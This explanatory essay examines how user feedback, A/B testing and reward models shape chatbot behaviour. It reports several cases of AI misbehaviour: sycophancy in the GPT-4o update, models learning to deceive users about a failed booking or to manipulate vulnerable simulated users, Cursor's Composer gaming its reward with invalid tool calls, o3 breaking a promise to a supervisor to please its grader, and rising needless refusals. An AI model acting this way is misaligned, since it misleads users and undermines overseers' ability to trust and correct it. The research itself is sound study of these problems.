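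The researchers compared three versions of the reward model with no reward model at all, giving each to a separate group of new users for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so a company that judged them by conversation length alone would have chosen the worst one for its longer-term goal. In other tests, selection lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

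Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were four stars, the maximum, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length. One that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that ratings are more useful for avoiding bad replies than for finding excellent ones. These experiments measured how long people talked and whether they returned, so they don't show how selection changed the chatbot's style.

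### One cycle at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model began as Llama 3.1. Meta tested the first seven versions mostly inside the company, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and released eight more versions by spring 2025.

Suppose the panicking presenter writes to one of these characters, a gruff sea captain. Meta logs the message along with millions of others. Software removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, discards near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample, so that a few popular characters don't dominate.

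If the conversation is kept, a paid annotator reads the captain's description, the messages so far and two possible replies, and picks the more engaging one. Annotators also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and sometimes rewrite a bad reply. In a separate task, they talk to characters themselves and mark replies that break character. The researchers train a reward model on the annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. They also train smaller models to predict user signals, such as whether the user will answer within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

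Training then has three stages. First, language models write several replies to each sampled message, and the highest-scoring reply becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning if its score is high enough. Second, a small round of DPO makes urgent fixes to safety and style. Third, reinforcement learning raises the score from the annotators' reward model. If the new version passes a set of internal tests, it typically gets 10% of traffic for a week, and the current version gets another 10% over the same week.

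Paid annotators therefore supplied the main reward. The researchers tried five user signals and kept two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, which they used only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. Ordinary users had more influence through their conversations, which supplied the situations the model practised on, and through their behaviour in the A/B tests, which showed Meta which versions worked.

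A model trained on recent traffic did 10.6% better on depth of engagement than a copy trained on traffic from earlier versions. Annotators' choices also went out of date. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted choices in live chats from the next three batches only 50–51% of the time, no better than chance. Reward models trained on some of each new batch were right 63–67% of the time. Changes in the chatbot and in the conversations may both have contributed, but either way the company had to keep paying for new judgements.

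### Engagement

Nie and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active. If people in the comparison group sent 100 messages a week, a 19.4% gain in depth would mean about 119 messages.

The table compares each public version with the one in use before it. A reward model's win rate is the share of prompts on which it scores the new version's reply above the old one's. One win rate comes from users' conversations and the other from conversations that Meta's staff and contractors held with the model.

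| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

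Nie and colleagues state that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their detailed results show that only six did. Some of the smaller gains are within the margin of error, though the trend is still clearly upward.

Better replies don't explain all of the gains. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which the researchers credit with a 1.7% gain in breadth, equal to that version's whole improvement. In version 10, the model began sending pictures unasked, which they call the main reason for that version's gain. A one-week test also can't show whether people stay more active after the novelty wears off, or whether the extra conversation benefits them.

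### Changes in style

The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% to 63.0%, and the share of preachy replies fell from 26.9% to 18.6%. A language model classified the replies for both measures.

Live users can't have caused most of these changes. The figures for preachiness end with version 6, before the public launch, and those for sentiment end with version 8, released three weeks after the launch. More than half of the rise in sentiment had happened by version 7. The feedback behind these changes came from annotators and staff. A separate measure suggests that the model kept getting less preachy after the launch, with the share of replies free of preaching rising from 88.5% in version 8 to 94.9% in version 11.

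Nie and colleagues report a 238.5% change in the share of replies with emojis, with a spike in versions 11 and 12, but their detailed results don't show this spike. In those results, the share fell from 27.8% in version 1 to 16.7% in version 12. The 238.5% exactly matches the increase in replies with lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%. Emojis may have increased in some way that the share of replies doesn't capture, such as more emojis in each reply. Nie and colleagues say they corrected the spike in later versions by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, but the published figures for emojis stop at version 12, so they don't show the correction.

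The model also developed catchphrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of cases, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The researchers found that the model tended to copy such habits from its training conversations, so they wrote a program to remove many of the phrases from that data. Repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%.

Meta's stated aim was "engaging, human-like conversations", but none of these measures shows whether the model became more human-like. The average reply shrank from 68 tokens (words or parts of words) in version 8 to 45 in version 15. That brought replies closer to the way people text, although the growing use of lists over the same period had the opposite effect. Nobody tested whether users took the characters for people, and nobody compared the characters' writing with human chat.

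The training weakened some other abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. By version 14 the mathematics score had risen to 58.7%, but the score on one programming test had fallen to 55.8%, from the original model's 86.0%.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, was over-optimized for the reward model. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest win rate of any version, but among users depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

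Version 12 had shown a warning sign before the A/B test. Its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7%, meaning that a reward model scored the old version higher more often. Nie and colleagues concluded that the new model had been fitted too closely to the kind of traffic used to train the reward model. They decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning.

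They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the 65% limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user prompts and the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did very well. The limit is therefore a rule of thumb drawn from one failure. The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning, since it was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, though eight versions are too few to be sure.

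### Why Meta didn't train directly on user signals

After version 12, the researchers kept user signals out of reinforcement learning because they had found four biases in them. Users often give a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, as they say thanks and goodnight, which rewards the kind of flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

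The other two biases concern what the signal model learns to recognise. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so the model can predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone. It can also rely too heavily on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. If the captain's previous message delighted the presenter, his next one may get a high score whatever it contains.

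Han and colleagues had trained models for Meta AI, the company's general assistant, directly on such a signal, and their experiment shows the effect that the end-of-conversation bias can have. They used the heart emoji, which people attach to about 0.1% of replies. They trained three models identically except for the weight on a reward model that predicted hearts, which was 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

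| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Replies became "more positive and bubbly" in tone but barely changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The three models differed only in the weight given to hearts, so this comparison is stronger evidence than CharacterFlywheel that users' reactions can change a model's tone.

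Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people gave hearts when they were leaving. Training made the assistant say goodbye more often and ask about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, the model with the highest weight answered every message with another farewell. Chai's reward for continued conversation instead kept people talking. In both cases, the timing of the signal influenced what training rewarded.

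The 28% increase also came from very few people, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The data don't show whether the users who left no heart liked the new tone.

### Emojis that the reward model couldn't see

To test whether the reward model causes habits like overusing emojis, as developers usually assume, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

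They attribute the increase to the conversations in the training data. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so if the captain used emojis earlier in a conversation, his next reply will probably contain them too. The researchers now clean up these conversations before training and also check the reward model.

That explains why the model used emojis, but it doesn't fully explain why it used more of them as training went on. Emojis may have accompanied something else that the reward model could detect. A reply may still sound excited after its emojis are removed, and if excited replies score well, training makes them more common, along with the emojis they contain. This would be the covariance effect described earlier. Repeating the experiment with emoji-free conversations would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test.

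### Who corrected the loop

Nie and colleagues describe their process as "self-correcting" because bad habits that appeared in one version usually faded within the next few. Needless refusals of internal test prompts, for example, rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, then fell to 13% by version 14.

In most of the cases they describe in detail, people corrected the problem. Staff rewrote the annotators' guidelines to reduce emojis, filtered out the catchphrases, and penalised very long replies when the model got stuck repeating itself. When the model answered Hindi speakers in English, the team found that the reward model scored English replies higher, and collected new preference pairs to fix this. More training on the same reward would probably have made the problem worse.

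Users helped expose problems. Without the A/B test of version 12, Meta might have trusted the reward model's high score. But the drop in engagement showed only that something was wrong, and staff had to find the cause and decide what to change. The researchers acknowledge part of this by saying the process corrects itself if "comprehensive monitoring" is in place.

What a company monitors also limits which problems it corrects. Meta's main measures of replies included refusals, preachiness, formatting and sentiment, but not flattery or emotional dependence. Meta treated a rise in positive sentiment as an improvement. If some of that rise came from flattery that users enjoyed, engagement would have gone up and nothing in the loop would have reduced the flattery.

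### Learning from what users write

A written complaint contains more information than a heart reaction because it often explains what was wrong. Jin and colleagues developed a method, RLHI, that uses such complaints to rewrite replies and then trains the model on the rewritten versions. In a test with ten participants, who each compared 50 pairs of replies, the retrained model won 72.6% of comparisons with the original Llama model. In a second version of the method, a reward model picks the best and worst of 64 replies based on a summary of the user's tastes. This version did about as well, winning 74.0% of comparisons.

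Raw complaints helped little, however. The first method raised scores on an automatic test of user satisfaction by 23.4 points with a filter that removed poor rewrites and low-quality prompts, but by only 2.5 points without it. Some users had asked for harmful things or contradicted their earlier requests. Data from 1,268 people also worked better than the same amount of data from ten.

The users in this study wanted a different tone from the Meta users who gave hearts. Their past conversations with ChatGPT suggest that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly one. Many people probably used ChatGPT for work, while hearts came disproportionately from people seeking company. A company that trained on feedback from one group could produce a tone the other dislikes.

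Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from the user's next message without a reward model or preference pairs. They compare how probable the model finds each word of its own reply before and after it reads that message:

training signal for a word = log [ P(word, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(word, given the conversation) ]

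In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 60% at first and 6% once the complaint was in its context. The signal for the comma is log(0.06/0.60), or about −2.3, so training makes the longer answer less likely. "YES" keeps its high probability, so its signal is close to zero.

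Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14,000 real conversations raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9% and did not lower its scores on the other tests. A smaller Qwen model gained more on AlpacaEval but became slightly worse at difficult math and coding problems.

It is less clear how far the model should generalise from one complaint. Someone who wants a one-word answer about water may want three paragraphs about a medical diagnosis, and another user may want three paragraphs every time. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message can imply several changes suited to different situations, or provide no reliable basis for a lasting change. It proposes limiting each change to the conditions that the feedback supports.

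Neither RLHI nor Kleine Buening's method has been shown to work in a loop with real users. Jin and colleagues trained on fixed logs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could keep adapting to a person.

### Systems that keep learning

Some companies now run such loops continuously. *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* describes the loop at MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax collects signals such as how long people stay and when they ask for a new reply, filters them, trains the model on them, releases the new version and starts again. The main danger it reports is a loss of variety. Training often overfits by the second pass through the data, so MiniMax stops early when replies become too similar. A model that served the average taste would be worst for fans of unusual characters.

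MiniMax also found that long-term users could dislike a better model. These users were used to a character's way of speaking, and a sudden change of style felt like a violation of the character. An update that improves the average reply can therefore make the product worse for the people most attached to it.

Cursor, which makes tools for programmers, has the fastest published retraining cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass automatic tests. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The new version was also 10% faster, which may explain some of the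 improvement, since one extra second of delay at Chai shortened conversations by 3%.

Composer's training went wrong in two ways. Cursor at first discarded any attempt in which the model sent an invalid command to a tool. The model began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

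Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because people trying to get work done will notice. That is plausible for programmers, who can see whether their code works. A lonely person talking to an AI companion has no comparable test, and may respond well to behaviour that a developer should correct.

*SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI continually tests new standing instructions for its mental health chatbot, Ash, on live users, without retraining the model. Clinicians review the candidate instructions, and those that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy are dropped. The company chooses among the rest mainly by whether users return the next day.

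Slingshot chose this measure over symptom questionnaires because it is recorded automatically. The company also cites evidence that people who used Ash more saw larger improvements in depression. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, and those who no longer need it have a good reason to stop.

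## When approval rewards flattery and manipulation

A rating records how a reply seems to someone when they rate it. Whether the reply helps them may depend on facts they can't check or on what happens later, so a system trained on approval can please its raters and leave them worse off. Suppose the panicking presenter asks a chatbot to look over their slides, one of which has a wrong sales figure. If the chatbot calls the slides perfect, the presenter may well give it a thumbs-up that night. They learn about the mistake the next day, in front of an audience, after the company has already recorded the rating.

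Research on this problem deals with warmth, agreement and deception, which are easy to confuse. Warmth is about tone, and a chatbot can sympathise with a presenter while pointing out a wrong figure in their slides. Agreement is about content, and it becomes sycophancy when the chatbot endorses or praises the slides against the evidence. Deception means causing a false belief, for example by claiming to have fixed the figure when the attempt failed. A chatbot can also manipulate people without lying, by leaving out the risks of something they are considering.

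### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

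A modest change in the weights on the reward signals can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting reply 0.5 above an agreeing one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1 higher. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the correcting reply leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing reply leads by 0.1. Under the RLHF formula with β = 0.1, the first weighting multiplies the odds of a correction by about 7, while the second divides them by nearly 3. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights, but they illustrate how training could go from discouraging sycophancy to encouraging it.

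The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's explanation of how they combined was preliminary. In its accounts, OpenAI describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The incident shows that a company can release a sycophantic model while its measures of user approval look good, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy the thumbs signal caused.

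Before OpenAI released the update, automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The company chose to follow the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

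By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI was convinced by early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the fuller account, it promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

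Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch flattery only if people tired of it, and some users protested when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o. A sycophancy test or a tester with the power to stop a launch offers better protection against flattery that users keep enjoying, because neither depends on users becoming dissatisfied.

### Sycophancy in later models

Companies' own tests suggest that sycophancy has fallen since then. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* shows that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early live tests.

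For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic used software to find about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. Another language model judged 9% of these conversations sycophantic, but the rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer, compared with 9% when they didn't, and people pushed back most often when discussing relationships.

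To reduce this, Anthropic generated artificial conversations about relationships that contained the same kinds of pressure. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The reward came from these grades, so a reply couldn't earn it by pleasing the person who had asked. Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because much else changed between the two models. The test also used conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which may exaggerate the gain.

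Other results for the same model were less impressive. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". On Anthropic's automated audit, it scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Correcting for sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but cautions about "wet blanket" responses.

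Myra Cheng's academic study of agreeable AI, published in *Science* in March 2026, found much higher rates when it compared the advice of 11 models with that of people. Lee reports that people endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time and that the models' rate was 49 percentage points higher. In about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 9%, because the Reddit stories were chosen as cases where agreement was probably wrong, while many people who ask Claude for guidance have a sensible plan that deserves support.

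Instructions also seem to reduce sycophancy. In a Georgia Tech simulation that Lee describes, telling a chatbot not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that endorsed delusions. Companies can therefore address the problem with little effort, if they are willing to offer a chatbot that some users will like less.

### Warmth and accuracy

The GPT-4o update made the model both warmer and more agreeable, so we can't tell from it whether warmth alone does harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by changing the tone of a model's training examples while trying to keep their content the same.

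They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o. The models became warmer, according to human raters and the warmth measure that Cheng and colleagues had developed alongside HumT.

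The warm models made more mistakes. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers then added a sentence to each question, in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude toward the model or a mistaken belief. The table gives the difference in error rate between the warm models and the originals:

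| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. (The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.)

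Several checks point to warmth as the cause. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Except for the smallest, they also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the extra errors, and a company relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

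The rewriting is a possible weak point because GPT-4o may have softened some facts along with the tone, and the researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. But instructing three of the models to be warmer, with no rewritten examples, also tended to reduce accuracy, though by a smaller amount and less consistently.

No crowd took part in the training, so the study shows how warmth can affect accuracy, but not whether human approval makes models warmer. The evidence on that is mixed. Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant more bubbly, but the replies people preferred in Cheng's five collections were slightly less warm than those they rejected. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, and that examples of kind but frank disagreement, such as a good therapist's, might teach a model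 to combine them.

### Manipulating simulated users

Agreeing with users may be only the easiest way to win their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what else a model might learn if a company repeatedly trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used a small Llama 3 model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, partly because testing this on real people would have been unethical.

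In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on their ratings. There were four kinds of conversation, which led to different kinds of harm:

| Conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| A user asks about politics | To agree strongly with even extreme views |
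| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking succeeded |

The model agreed with users in the therapy and political conversations, deceived them in the booking conversations, and manipulated them when giving advice about risky choices. This harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had hardly shown any outside the advice conversations. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

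At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users do so. These users' backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

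Such a small share is enough because, in the formula for preference training, the ideal trained model's replies to a prompt depend only on the rewards for replies to that prompt, not on how many users send similar prompts. Suppose encouragement earns one point more than good advice from a vulnerable user and one point less from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average reward by 0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable 2% would raise it by 0.02. Having few vulnerable users slows learning because the model gets less practice, but it doesn't change which behaviour scores best, provided the model can tell the users apart.

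Feedback from users is riskier in one respect than feedback from paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's message often reveals a good deal about the person who will rate the answer, so the model can learn to adapt its tricks to that person.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Second, they used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful-looking conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the filter removed the obvious deception and missed subtler manipulation, which was still rewarded. The model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of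 it instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained therapy model scored the same as the original because the tests contained nothing that resembled a vulnerable user. To detect the change, a developer would have had to inspect conversations like those used in training.

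These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the researchers describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. The main uncertainty is whether real people reward harmful replies as the simulated users did. The later GPT-4o update is evidence that real users reward agreement, but it didn't reveal any targeting of vulnerable people. For deception, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human evaluators, in which RLHF made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right.

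### Siding with the grader

A model might learn reward-seeking, the habit of working out what its grader will reward, instead of separate tricks for winning approval. Apollo Research and OpenAI designed the experiment mentioned earlier to detect this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two.

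Both copies then faced the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and it could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. The researchers applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
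|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. In one case the late version wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and still broke the promise.

The late version might simply have been better at absorbing the documents, or more obedient to any authority it read about. To check, the researchers set different authorities against each other on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to follow the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership grew during training, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The researchers also tested several other explanations, and none accounted for the result.

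The study examines deception and obedience to a grader, and does not directly address warmth or flattery. Its grader was a program that checked code, and the evidence for growth during training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat, where it might rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users. A model trained mostly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might learn to reason about what will earn a thumbs-up, but nobody has shown this with the same method.

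If a model did learn this, tests for sycophancy would become less reliable. A model that recognised such a test could answer frankly because it expected the grader to reward that, and then flatter people in ordinary use. Its written reasoning might not reveal this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, but also finds that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning.

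### Whether A/B tests select for keeping users

A company could remove user approval from training and still select for it through A/B tests, which companies commonly run before releasing a chatbot change to everyone. If a company keeps only the changes that increase usage, its chatbot will gradually acquire whatever traits keep people using it. Some of those traits, like correct answers, are useful. Others, such as flattery, needless follow-up questions or a reluctance to say "I don't know", keep people talking without helping them.

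A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose each update changes helpfulness by a random amount *h* and flattery by an unrelated random amount *f*, both equally likely to go up or down and typically about one unit in size. Helpfulness matters four times as much to users:

change in usage = 4*h* + *f*

If *h* and *f* follow normal distributions and the company releases only updates that increase usage, the average released update raises helpfulness by 0.77 units and flattery by 0.19. After 20 such updates, flattery has risen by almost 4 units, although nobody intended it. The covariance result applies to a company's release decisions as well as to training.

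The usual reply is that people also leave products that don't help them. The model partly supports this, since helpfulness rises four times as fast as flattery. Real updates aren't random either, because developers mostly try to make a product more useful. Each A/B test also yields little more than a yes or no, so it shapes behaviour far more weakly than a reward model that scores every reply. If flattery drives people away, the coefficient of *f* is negative and the same selection removes flattery.

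The disagreement is therefore about how flattery affects usage over the length of a test. Hall and Hart's experiment suggests that flattery increases usage in the short run, since people were keener to return to the validating chatbot than to the one that challenged them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real use. It examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations in which Claude risked undermining their judgement, and found that the ratings tended to be favourable. However, the ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

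The GPT-4o update provides evidence for both sides. The sycophantic model did better in the A/B test, which fits the argument. But user feedback helped alert OpenAI to the problem within days of the full release, so people didn't simply accept whatever flattered them. The flattery was unusually blatant, though, and a milder version might have done as well in the test without drawing complaints.

A longer A/B test would help only if the harm eventually made people use the product less, which is doubtful for personal advice. Lee reports that in Cheng's 2026 study, on one exploratory measure, the share of people who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% after they talked to the flattering AI, yet they trusted it more. Someone who loses a friend by not apologising may never blame the chatbot, and may have more reason to talk to it.

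## Change without retraining: conversation history, memory and human intermediaries

A chatbot can also change how it treats someone without retraining, because each message adds to the text it reads. A new conversation starts fresh unless the product has saved notes about the user.

In the experiments that tracked these changes, models often moved toward their default manner, or away from it when the topic was emotional, rather than steadily closer to what the user wanted. People can also change what the public sees of an AI system by selecting and editing its output, even if the system itself stays the same.

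### Imitation of earlier turns

Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, which is how emojis persisted in Meta's characters even when the reward model's input didn't include emojis. People imitate each other too. Someone who has just heard "I gave you the book" is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother".

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, tested whether models copy grammar more than people do. The study used 707 short English dialogues in which a model had replaced one speaker's later lines, so Eberstadt could compare each of its replies with what the person had said at the same point. Software identified the grammatical rules used in each sentence, such as forming a noun phrase from an article and a noun. Eberstadt then checked which rules from the previous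 line reappeared in the reply, for eight base models and the instruction-tuned version of each.

All the instruction-tuned models reused more of the other speaker's grammar than the human had, with the odds of a given rule reappearing 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. But their replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match by accident, and they overlapped more even with lines from unrelated conversations. After Eberstadt adjusted for the amount of structure, three of the eight no longer differed measurably from people, and the other five copied only modestly more. The base models copied most, with odds 2.0 to 2.5 times the human level. On this narrow measure of how similarly models and people behave, instruction tuning seems to bring models closer to people. However, the dialogues came from websites for English learners, and two lines about the same topic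 may share grammar without imitation.

Corrections and praise also stay in the conversation. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that they accumulate alongside the system's guesses about what the user wants, until replies depend more on those guesses than on the latest message. In Yao's example, an assistant infers how much a tired user fears losing their job and keeps urging them to finish a report, even though they have refused several times. The essay offers no data, so its claim about long conversations is a hypothesis.

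### Drift toward the default

Standing instructions can have less effect as a conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and others in which Llama 2, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes their proposed explanation, which is that the network gives the instructions less weight as other text accumulates. A 100-word instruction makes up half of a 200-word conversation but only 1% of a 10,000-word one.

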